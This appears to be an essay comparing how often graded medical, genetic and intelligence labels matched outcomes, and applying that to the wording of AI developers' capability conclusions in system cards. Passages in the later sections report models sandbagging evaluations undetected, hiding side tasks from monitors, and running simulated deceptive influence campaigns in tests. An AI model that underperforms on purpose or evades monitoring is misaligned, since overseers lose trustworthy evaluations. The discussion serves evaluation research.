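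Selenius and colleagues left ESID's 2014 definition out of the comparison, partly because they thought its exclusion of patients with low IgG and IgM but normal IgA was debatable. So eighteen years after the original criteria, there was still no agreement on who had CVID.

ESID began to reform its registry in 2011, and the latest version of its *Working definitions for clinical diagnosis of PID* dates from November 2019. A patient can now enter the registry by having a defect in a recognised gene or by meeting the clinical criteria for a disorder. This roughly matches the 1999 division between definitive and probable diagnoses. But the 2014 definition of CVID has no tiers, so "possible CVID" has no direct successor. The review *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* predicts that the definitions will need further updates as research continues.

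Anyone counting in 2019 how many diagnoses had survived would have had to choose between the old definitions and the new ones. With the old definitions, they could have checked whether patients still met the 1999 criteria, even if immunologists no longer used them. Applying the new ones would have tested whether a physician in 2019 would make the same diagnosis, but some diagnoses would have failed only because the definition had changed.

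### Which changes was the 98% meant to cover?

A diagnosis can change because it was wrong, because the disease changed, or because immunologists redefined the category. The nine Finnish patients with lymphoma or another blood disease were probably misdiagnosed, since their low antibody levels seem to have had another cause from the start. The disease itself changed in the child from the IgA study who developed CVID. The Irish patient with activated PI3K-delta syndrome had a reasonable diagnosis until researchers described a more specific one.

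These reasons can be hard to tell apart. When a child's antibodies return to normal at 16, the disease may seem to have changed. One could equally say that the child had a transient deficiency all along and the first diagnosis was incomplete, since physicians can recognise a transient deficiency only once it has ended. Similarly, if a patient was diagnosed with CVID in 2000 and found in 2015 to have a newly discovered gene defect, the diagnosis was wrong by 2015 standards, though it was correct by the standards of the time.

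Taken literally, the 1999 assumption about keeping "the same diagnosis" covers all three reasons. This makes little difference for a definitive diagnosis based on a mutation, because the mutation does not go away, and a disease defined by one gene is unlikely to lose many patients when researchers discover another. Most of the remaining risk is error, such as mistaking a harmless variant for a harmful one. A 98% chance of keeping the diagnosis seems plausible for these patients, although nobody has measured it.

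The assumption that a definitive diagnosis will stand is less plausible when the diagnosis rests on a blood level alone, as in IgA deficiency, because the level can return to normal or other antibodies can fall as well. Both happened in the group of 70 children within a few years. The single figure for all definitive diagnoses therefore covered disorders whose diagnoses could change for quite different reasons.

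For a probable diagnosis, the third reason may matter most. In 1999 a physician could estimate the chance of having missed a lymphoma or a known gene defect, because other physicians had made the same mistakes and recorded them. Nobody could estimate how many genes researchers would discover by 2019, or predict how committees would redefine CVID. An estimate that allows for such changes is partly a forecast about immunology, and examining the patient more carefully would do little to improve it.

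The practical remedy is to record why each diagnosis changed and count the three kinds of change separately. An AI evaluation team would need to do the same. Its conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability might be wrong when published, might stop being true when someone gives the model better tools, or might no longer apply because the developer has changed the threshold. A team that gives its conclusion an 85% chance of later confirmation has to say beforehand which of these would count as a failure.

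## Have other graded labels matched the probabilities attached to them?

Nobody has counted how many patients whose diagnoses were graded with the 1999 labels kept those diagnoses. But geneticists, radiologists and intelligence analysts have also attached probabilities to words, and researchers have compared judgments with outcomes in all three fields.

The geneticists' labels are closest to the immunologists', because many definitive diagnoses depend on someone first judging a gene variant harmful. In 2015 the Association for Molecular Pathology and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published a guideline with five categories for variants: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. The committee that wrote it defined "likely" as more than 90% certainty and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. Harrison and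 Rehm (2019), in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, explain that the committee thought 90% was high enough for physicians to act on and for downgrades to be infrequent.

Laboratories classify a variant by grading each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, rather than by estimating the 90% directly. The evidence includes how rare the variant is and whether relatives with the disease also carry it. The guideline lists which combinations are enough for each category. Experts chose these combinations by consensus, but according to *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*, later work showed that they fit Bayes' rule well. In that model, a supporting item multiplies the odds that a variant causes disease by 2.08, a moderate item by 2.08² (about 4.3) and a strong item by 2.08⁴ (about 19).

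Suppose a variant starts with a 10% chance of causing disease, or odds of 1 to 9. One strong and one moderate item of evidence, together enough for the label "likely pathogenic", multiply those odds by about 81, giving odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The rules are therefore consistent with the 90% figure, but this doesn't prove that nine in ten variants with the label cause disease, because the multipliers came from fitting the model to the rules. Only follow-up can show whether the rules are right.

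### One database, three answers

Laboratories submit their classifications of variants to ClinVar, a free public database maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. Harrison and Rehm counted how many of the classifications made since January 2016 had been changed by the same laboratories by July 2019. Of 36,808 "likely pathogenic" classifications, 796 (2.2%) had changed. Laboratories had moved 625 of these up to pathogenic, 165 down to uncertain, and six to likely benign or benign.

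Of the 631 variants that got a definite answer, 625 (99.1%) turned out to be pathogenic. Judging the 90% rule by this figure leaves out the 165 variants that laboratories had downgraded to uncertain, some of which are probably harmless.

Harrison and Rehm therefore made a second estimate that included the 165 downgraded variants. When laboratories reclassified variants that had started out as uncertain, 25.4% moved towards pathogenic and 74.6% towards benign. If the downgraded variants split in the same way, 42 of them would turn out to be pathogenic. The total would then be 667 pathogenic variants out of 796, or 83.8%, which is below the promised 90%.

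Harrison and Rehm called this figure a worst case, because a variant that was once likely pathogenic probably has more evidence behind it than a typical uncertain one. Later data support them. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, studied four laboratories that divide the uncertain category into high, middle and low. These laboratories downgraded 62 likely pathogenic variants, 39 of them only to the high subcategory. When the laboratories reclassified variants that had started in that subcategory, 42% moved up. Using 42% instead of 25.4% for all 165 variants would raise the estimate from 83.8% to about 87%.

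A third way, which Harrison and Rehm did not use, is to count the original classifications that were not downgraded. Laboratories downgraded 171 of 36,808, so about 99.5% were not. This figure may overstate the evidence for the 90% rule because it counts 36,012 unchanged classifications as successes, and many of those may be unchanged only because nobody looked at them again. Only 1.7% of the original classifications had reached a final answer.

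The same dataset gives 99.1%, 83.8% or 99.5%, depending on how one treats the variants of unknown status. All three also depend on laboratories' later opinions, since "pathogenic" is a judgment rather than a direct observation of disease.

The average also hides differences between kinds of variant. Among reclassified variants, 88.7% of those predicted to disable a gene moved up to pathogenic, compared with 71.1% of missense variants, which change a single building block of a protein. Someone who knew the kind of variant could have given a better estimate than someone who knew only the label.

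Other researchers have also taken reassurance from incomplete counts. *Variant curation and interpretation in hereditary cancer genes*, a study of a Latin American cancer programme, reports that of 25 likely pathogenic variants that were reclassified, 22 became pathogenic. The study treats this 88% as agreeing with the 90% definition. But the figure covers only variants that changed category, and testing the definition would also require knowing what happened to the rest.

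### Re-examining every variant

In *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* (2023), Bartolomaeus, Hentschel and colleagues, a German team, re-examined every variant reported in a study published about five years earlier. The study covered 152 families in which the parents were related and at least one child had a developmental disorder. The original researchers had sequenced the families' exomes, the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and had last evaluated the data in 2015 and 2016.

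Twenty of those variants had been classified as likely pathogenic. Six rose to pathogenic, five stayed the same and eight fell to uncertain. The last one could not be classified because the team no longer considered the link between the gene and the disorder established. Only 11 of the 20 (55%) kept their label or rose to pathogenic, compared with 99.5% in ClinVar. Pathogenic classifications held up much better, with 35 of 37 variants remaining pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

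In a larger review of the same kind, cardiologists in Girona, Spain, re-examined 1,425 variants that their unit had reported between 2012 and 2021 (Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues, 2024, *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*). Of the 226 variants originally graded likely pathogenic, 26 rose to pathogenic, 49 stayed the same, 105 fell to uncertain, and 46 fell to likely benign or benign.

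The three ways of counting give very different results for the three datasets. The figures for the exome and Girona studies are new calculations, and the middle row uses ClinVar's 25.4% throughout:

| What counts as success | ClinVar | Exome study | Girona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic, among variants that reached an answer | 99.1% | 100% (6 of 6) | 36% |
| Pathogenic, among all variants that changed, with the fate of uncertain ones extrapolated | 83.8% | 57% | 30% |
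| Not downgraded, among all variants | 99.5% | 55% | 33% |

The exome study doesn't refute the 90% rule, even though nearly half of its twenty likely pathogenic variants lost that label. A variant downgraded to uncertain may still cause disease, because the downgrade means only that the evidence no longer meets the standard. The share that are pathogenic would be below 90% only if at least three of the twenty were harmless, and the team did not find that any were.

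The Girona results are worse. Of the variants labeled likely pathogenic, 46 turned out to be benign or likely benign, so the success rate could be at most 80%. But the unit had classified all 46 under its own rules, before the 2015 guideline came out. They show how unreliable a label can be without an agreed standard, but don't measure how often the guideline's own labels fail.

### How much does selective checking explain?

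Most laboratories reassess a variant when they see it in another patient, when a physician asks, or when new guidelines appear. A variant that never turns up again can keep its label for years, like a diagnosis that no one reviews. Counting these unreviewed labels as correct makes the label look more reliable than it is.

Suppose that laboratories call 1,000 variants likely pathogenic and that 800 of them cause disease. If the laboratories re-examine 100 at random, they should find about 20 mistakes. Counting every call that was not overturned as correct gives a success rate of 98%, while counting only the re-examined variants gives 80%, which is the true rate. If they instead re-examine the 100 most doubtful variants and find 50 mistakes, the two methods give 95% and 50%, although the true rate is still 80%.

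It is hard to tell whether the way variants are selected for reassessment in ClinVar favours upgrades or downgrades. Finding a variant in a second patient with the same disease is evidence that it is harmful, so reassessments prompted by new patients may favour upgrades. Physicians may also ask for a review because the variant doesn't seem to explain the patient's illness, which would favour downgrades.

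Data from the four laboratories that Bennett and colleagues studied give a rough idea of how much difference the unexamined variants make. Across all categories, only 3.3% of variants changed classification. Two of the laboratories recorded how often they evaluated each variant, and both had evaluated the vast majority only once. Among variants evaluated at least twice, 12% changed at one laboratory and 25% at the other, about four to eight times the overall rate.

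The laboratories also reclassified 3.3% of likely pathogenic variants, and 22% of those changes were downgrades, so they downgraded about 0.7% of these variants. Multiplying this by four to eight suggests that they would have downgraded between 3% and 6% if they had re-evaluated them all. This estimate is crude because the multiplier comes from all categories and the laboratories did not choose variants for re-evaluation at random, but it is far below the 40% of variants that fell to uncertain in the exome study.

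Selective checking therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap. A second comparison also suggests this. Among variants that changed category, 21% were downgraded in ClinVar and 57% in the exome study. If ClinVar's laboratories had simply re-examined too few variants, chosen at random, the proportion downgraded should have been about the same in both.

The age of the original classification probably explains more. The Girona team re-examined variants from every year by the same method, so selective checking can't explain the differences between years. More than 40% of the variants reported in each year up to 2017 changed category, compared with 35% of those from 2018 and under 5% of those from 2021. These figures include variants first classified as pathogenic or uncertain, but they show that a complete review changes few recent classifications.

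There was more time for new evidence and new rules to change the older classifications. The original exome researchers used the first version of the ACMG guideline, while Bartolomaeus and colleagues also applied British guidance from 2020. Bartolomaeus and colleagues expected fewer downgrades among variants classified by current standards. ClinVar's follow-up lasted at most three and a half years, and only months for variants submitted near the end.

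The two groups of variants also differed. ClinVar's come from many kinds of patients, mostly through clinical laboratories, whereas the exome study's came from a research project on families with related parents. Children in such families inherit many rare variants in two identical copies, which makes it easier to identify the wrong one as the cause. The exome study's sample was also only twenty variants, so the 95% confidence interval for the share downgraded to uncertain is wide, from about 19% to 64%, though even the lower end is far above any share in ClinVar.

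Neither ClinVar nor the exome study separates downgrades caused by new evidence from those caused by stricter rules or mistakes. Harrison and Rehm asked for this information. Without it, a reader can't tell how many of the eight downgraded exome variants a more careful geneticist would have labelled differently in 2016.

AI evaluators would make the equivalent mistake if they counted every unretested conclusion as confirmed. Developers who rarely revisited old models would then have the best record.

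### A check that doesn't rely on second opinions

Geneticists can also test their classifications against healthy people. In *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) examined the genomes of 2,504 adults who had been well enough to sign a consent form. They looked for variants linked to 48 inherited metabolic diseases that California screens newborns for. Many of these diseases are disabling or fatal in childhood without treatment. About one baby in 3,200 has one of them, so the researchers expected to find fewer than one affected person in the group.

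Based on the variants ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in 2014, eight of these adults should have had such a disease. By 2020 the number had fallen to one, even though the database had grown. Relative to the number of listed variants, the false-positive rate dropped by 97%. Eleven variants had caused the false positives over the years, and laboratories had reclassified ten of them by the end of 2020.

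One of the eleven, a variant in the MMAB gene, shows how a reasonable judgment can turn out wrong. Articles from 2002 and 2006 reported the variant in two patients with a severe metabolic disease and in none of the healthy people tested for comparison. ClinVar listed it as pathogenic in 2016. Larger databases then showed that about 1% of copies of the gene in people of African ancestry carry the variant. If it caused the disease, about one in 10,000 people of African ancestry would be affected, but the disease occurs in fewer than one in 50,000 births.

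Sharo and colleagues also examined HGMD, a commercial database whose staff collect variants from published research. HGMD changed its classifications only about a sixth as often as ClinVar but had a much higher false-positive rate, so the stability of their labels would have been a misleading way to compare the two databases. In 2020 HGMD's firmest category implied 11 affected adults, and adding its less certain category raised the number to 157.

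This test can't show whether "likely" means 90%, because it covers one group of diseases and so few of its variants were labeled "likely pathogenic" that leaving them out barely changed the results. It does show that frequent reclassification can mean a database is correcting its errors. Likewise, an evaluation team that has revised many conclusions may be more reliable than one that has revised none.

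### Breast scans and biopsies

Radiologists have an easier reference standard, because a biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious spot is cancer. Their labels come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology has updated since 1992. Bitencourt (2016), in *Subdividing BI-RADS category 4 breast lesions observed on magnetic resonance imaging*, notes that the system is also meant for auditing the centres that use it.

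Category 3, "probably benign", means the chance of cancer is no more than 2%, and the usual response is another scan within months. Category 4 means the finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy. It covers any chance of cancer from 2% to 95%, so it is not very informative by itself. *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4* gives the ranges for its three subdivisions: 2–10% for 4A, 10–50% for 4B and 50–95% for 4C. Radiologists don't always use these subdivisions, and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging argued that they should use them more often.

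*Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion Categorized by Age* reports results from Songklanagarind Hospital in Thailand, where the observed cancer rates were inside all three ranges. The labels did slightly less well on MRI scans in *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, where too many 4A findings turned out to be cancer. *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 18 articles with a wide spread of rates:

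| Category | Stated chance of cancer | Thai hospital | MRI study | Spread in 18 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 2–10% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 2.5–18.3% |
| 4B | 10–50% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 23.5–57.1% |
| 4C | 50–95% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 58.0–95.2% |

In every column, cancer was more common in 4B than in 4A and more common still in 4C, so the labels sorted patients well even where the cancer rates fell outside the stated ranges. But the ranges for 4B and 4C are so wide that they are easy to satisfy. The cancer rate among a radiologist's 4B findings could rise from 15% to 45% and stay within the stated range, although the two rates would mean very different things to a patient.

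Category 3 is defined more narrowly, as a chance of cancer of at most 2%. *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, by Elezaby, Mao and colleagues, used records from 500 American facilities between 2009 and 2018. Among the 220,672 women in this category who had either a biopsy or at least two years of follow-up scans, 0.91% had cancer.

Radiologists had used the category in 470,155 examinations, so many women had no adequate follow-up. ClinVar has the same problem, but here one can work out how much it matters. If each examination involved a different woman, which makes the missing group as large as possible, the women without follow-up would need a cancer rate of about 3%, more than three times the rate in the others, to push the overall rate above 2%. That could happen, but the two groups would have to differ greatly.

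Counting only the women who had an immediate biopsy would have overstated the cancer risk of findings labelled "probably benign" (category 3). *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a cancer rate of 1.86% over two years for category 3 findings after a recall from screening. HealthDay (2020) describes a study by Berg and colleagues of 45,202 women whose findings radiologists had called probably benign after such a recall. Of these, 1,574 had a biopsy straight away, and 4.6% of that group had cancer, more than twice the rate the label is meant to imply. The women sent for an immediate biopsy were presumably those who worried their physicians most.

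*Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* reports cancer rates of 17.5% for 4A and 70% for 4B, both well above the stated ranges. A related problem may have made these rates too high. They cover only 100 findings with complete imaging and biopsy records, and hospitals may keep fuller records for patients who turn out to have cancer.

### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

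Intelligence analysts often have to judge what will happen next, whereas grades for gene variants and breast lumps concern a condition that already exists, even if nobody can see it yet. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American agencies, gives analysts seven probability ranges with matching words. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The directive also tells analysts not to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is.

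In the best-known count of outcomes, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen and which would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their errors were mostly due to underconfidence, as events they thought probable happened more often than they had forecast and events they thought improbable happened less often.

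Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence in harder forecasts and in those that mattered more for policy. Analysts may have hedged because a confident mistake on an important subject would have serious consequences, though the data can't show their motives. Safety evaluators have a similar incentive when they write that they "cannot rule out" an ability. Such caution can be sensible in a decision, but it makes a stated probability less accurate.

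This is evidence that professionals can produce calibrated forecasts in ordinary work. It doesn't test the American vocabulary, because the Canadian analysts used their own system of numerical probabilities. Two American analysts could still mean different things by "likely".

### When labels matched their numbers

The labels with the best record concerned outcomes that someone could observe without relying on the original judgment. A pathologist can find cancer in a biopsy sample whatever the radiologist thought of the scan. But a laboratory that re-examines its own classification of a genetic variant often starts from much of the same evidence, so it may repeat its first mistake.

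The rules also have to stay much the same between the judgment and the check, but they changed too much for CVID and the exome variants. Fernandez-Falgueras and colleagues recommended re-examining variants every two years, because agreement with the original classification was good only for variants reported within the previous two years. A shorter follow-up period reduces the effect of changing rules, but leaves less time for real errors to show up in new evidence.

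A label that is accurate on average can be wrong for a particular group. At the Thai hospital, 51% of 4B findings in women over 60 were cancer, compared with one of 15 in women aged 35 or younger. Both rates are outside the 10–50% range, although the overall rate was near its middle. The difference can be even larger for category 3. A press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, cites preliminary results that as many as 15% of "probably benign" findings were cancer in women who had previously had breast cancer.

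The Girona data contain a similar difference, which the researchers did not report but which can be calculated from their percentages. Where physicians had diagnosed a disease of the heart muscle or heart rhythm, 47 of 112 likely pathogenic variants (42%) lost the label. In the remaining cases, sudden cardiac deaths with no established diagnosis, 104 of 114 (91%) lost it. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the age of the classifications, but it is also much harder to judge whether a variant causes a disease when nobody knows which disease the patient had.

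A label can't have a dependable probability unless different people apply it in the same way. The review *BI-RADS 3* reports considerable disagreement among radiologists about which findings are probably benign. Geneticists are trying to reduce such disagreement with a new points system. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave curators at clinical laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants. More than 90% of the curators agreed on 28 of the 30 when there were three broad categories, but with seven categories, agreement fell below 80% for four variants. For one missing stretch of DNA that should have been labelled "likely pathogenic", 16 curators chose that label and ten chose "uncertain".

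Those curators all worked from the same file. In ordinary practice, laboratories also differ in what evidence they have, so agreement is probably lower. Finer labels carry more information, but they also add boundaries over which careful people can disagree.

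## How firmly do AI evaluation reports state their conclusions now?

AI developers state their conclusions in ordinary sentences, whereas radiologists and geneticists choose from a fixed list of labels. Some of the developers' conclusions are definite. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had earlier said only that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

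The table sorts these phrases by what they assert, along with several from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| What the wording asserts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Present | OpenAI: Astra "meets our Critical threshold"; Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities" |
| Absent | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" |
| Not ruled out | OpenAI: "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities"; Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 "may cross the CB-1 threshold" |
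| Treated as present | Anthropic: earlier models "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| Inconclusive | Anthropic: whether Mythos 5.1 reached the upper tier for harmful manipulation |

Only the first two kinds of wording commit the developer to something that later evidence could contradict. If a developer writes that it can't rule out a dangerous ability, and better tests later show that the model never had it, the statement was still true when it was written. "Treated as present" describes a decision about safeguards, and "inconclusive" describes a test. Checking such conclusions for calibration would require the developer's estimate of how likely the model was to have the ability, and none of these phrases includes one.

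Even a definite conclusion can leave its exact claim unclear. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, "without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. At the launch, OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. This is close to the first condition but slightly weaker, because it allows a person to step in occasionally. Anyone checking the finding later would have to decide which description to test.

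Negative conclusions can also be vague. In 2025 Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A model could fit that description and still give a weapon-maker substantial help at several of those stages.

### What Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.1

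Anthropic's CB-1 finding appears in three rows of the table. In the executive summary of the September 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the chapter on weapons tests, it said the question was hard to answer with full confidence, but that the model was generally more capable than earlier models it had treated as having them. After presenting the automated test results, it wrote that the model "may cross" the threshold. Readers could reach different conclusions depending on which page they read.

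Part of the difference arises because Anthropic used the name CB-1 for two abilities. In the summary, it means meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon. The formal definition requires significant help with obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This is harder, so Anthropic could reasonably be sure of the first ability but unsure of the second.

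The developer also gave a practical reason for leaving such questions open. When it already has the safeguards that a threshold requires, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort before a release, but it leaves no clear conclusion to check later.

Anthropic states its conclusion on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, more firmly in the body than in the summary. It "determined" in the body that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, but in the summary it held its judgment "with some uncertainty". The sentence before that phrase covers both CB-1 and CB-2, so it isn't clear whether the uncertainty applies to one or both.

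The two statements are consistent. "Determined" probably refers to a formal decision under Anthropic's safety policy, which has to be yes or no even when the belief behind it is uncertain. But a reader who sees only the word "determined" may assume the evidence is strong. With an AI version of the 1999 labels, Anthropic could have given both the decision and its confidence in one line, such as "not crossed (probable)".

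The firmest wording in the card concerns automated research. Anthropic's policy covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, and the company wrote that this threat model "is not applicable" to Mythos 5.1. Yet the same card repeated that Anthropic's confidence in rating this risk as low had fallen since earlier reports. Models had reached top scores on its most concrete tests, so those tests were no longer very informative, and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It also acknowledged that its measures lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent speed-up. Readers could take "not applicable" to mean that the question doesn't arise, although Anthropic's own account suggests it was getting harder to answer.

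Anthropic's summary left out some of the hedges in an outside tester's findings. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It described other parts of its reasoning as tentative and said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic accurately wrote in the summary that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment, but did not indicate how cautious METR had been.

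METR also found that the model's result on one AI training task was consistent with an above-trend increase in certain research abilities. Anthropic's summary described the model's effect on the pace of the company's research as in line with current trends. Both could be true, since METR's finding is about a single task and Anthropic's statement is about the whole company, but the summary includes only the more reassuring one.

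On cybersecurity, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two tiers and wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The strength of that statement depends on how hard Anthropic looked for such capability. Two days later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The companies define their top levels differently, so an outsider can't tell from these conclusions whether Astra was more capable or OpenAI was more willing to say that a model had reached the top level.

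### An inconclusive result

Anthropic's framework also has two tiers for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

To test for this, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training run two campaigns, each lasting several weeks, on simulated social media platforms. One aimed to depress turnout for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions between groups of citizens. The simulation included obstacles such as account bans and posting limits. At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1's scores were in the range that Anthropic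 associates with Tier 2.

Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, for two reasons. It considered the test saturated, meaning the model had scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer clearly separated levels of ability near the threshold. And Claude had played the campaign's targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

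The second reason is stronger because part of the definition of Tier 2 concerns effects on people, and Anthropic had not tested people. Saturation usually makes it hard to tell how far above a threshold a model is. Unless the threshold was set too low, saturation doesn't cast doubt on whether the model has passed it.

A high score is still some evidence. Suppose a model with Tier 2 ability would score this high 90% of the time, and a model without it 45% of the time (both figures are invented). An evaluator who thought Tier 2 ability was 50% likely before the test should then think it about 67% likely after seeing the score. Readers can't tell from the word "inconclusive" whether Anthropic's own estimate was closer to 20% or 70%.

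In biology, Anthropic had also doubted what high test scores meant in the real world, but it applied the CB-1 safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold. For manipulation, it left the classification open while it worked on its safeguards and a more realistic test. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the labels "treated as present" and "inconclusive" don't by themselves show that the evidence was stronger in either case.

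### Conclusions graded by likelihood

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closer to a graded scheme, because many of its headings state a claim and how likely it is. For example, Anthropic rated "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely. The term roughly means undetected harmful tendencies that affect a model's behaviour in most situations. Anthropic called such misalignment "unlikely" in two of the four supporting claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

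Several weaker arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose that each "unlikely" argument alone would lower a 50% chance of such misalignment to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" argument would lower it to 35%. These numbers are illustrative and not Anthropic's. If the four arguments were independent, together they would lower the chance to about 2%. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, the chance might be no lower than 20%. A reader therefore needs to know how much the arguments overlap as well as the grade for each.

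Broad grades can also stay the same while the evidence shifts. Another claim in the *Risk Report* is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on one test of such capabilities. Anthropic decided that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had since moved to a stronger model for monitoring. That may be right, but because "unlikely" has no probability range attached, outsiders can't tell how much worse the result would have had to be to change the grade.

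### Whether the model was trying

A conclusion that a model lacks an ability assumes that its test results show the best it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding would weaken a conclusion that Astra lacked some ability, but it doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because completing a task shows that a model can do it.

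Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Just before its conclusion on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. All three companies have addressed the problem, which matters more for negative conclusions than for positive ones.

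Developers may also qualify a finding after they publish it. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It recorded the revision in a dated change log. Anyone who later grades a developer's conclusions needs such a log to know which wording to grade.

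### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, would make some of these conclusions easier to check. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it. The first version applies only to chemistry and biology benchmarks. Its checklist covers the threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and scored the test, elicitation, the model's results, how they compare with people's results, and how they are interpreted.

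The standard concerns reporting quality, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can share them with an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include a statement from that body in the published report.

Two of the items bear directly on how firm a conclusion is. The first is the rule-in and rule-out results for each test. The second is the conditions that would falsify the conclusion, including whether the developer registered them in advance. Unlike a rule-out result, which applies to one test, a falsification condition can draw on any evidence. For example, a team could state before testing that it would withdraw a conclusion of "no significant help to novices" if novices using the model did much better than a control group in a randomised trial.

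STREAM also calls for reports to state how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. This information would help a reader judge how much to rely on a conclusion, though it wouldn't give a probability.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. The seven included a full account of elicitation and concrete conditions for falsifying a conclusion. The reporting on individual tests often met far fewer criteria than the three reports combined. Google met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23.

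One of their examples shows how a missing detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, ran the harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

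All three assessors in the comparison had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that some of their judgments were subjective. For most tests, two of them worked independently before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have followed the published standard.

### Do later reports state what would change their conclusions?

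The Mythos 5.1 card does this partly for automated research. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it counts a lower score as evidence that the model can't. (This 85% is unrelated to the 85% in the 1999 criteria.) A higher score would not show that the model can, because Anthropic thinks that a model with that ability might score well above 85%.

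Anthropic's policy also names two conditions for crossing the research threshold. One is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic assesses partly by looking for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress caused by AI. These conditions are more concrete than anything Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 biology reports. But Anthropic withheld many of its acceleration measurements as sensitive, so outsiders can't check whether the second condition has been met.

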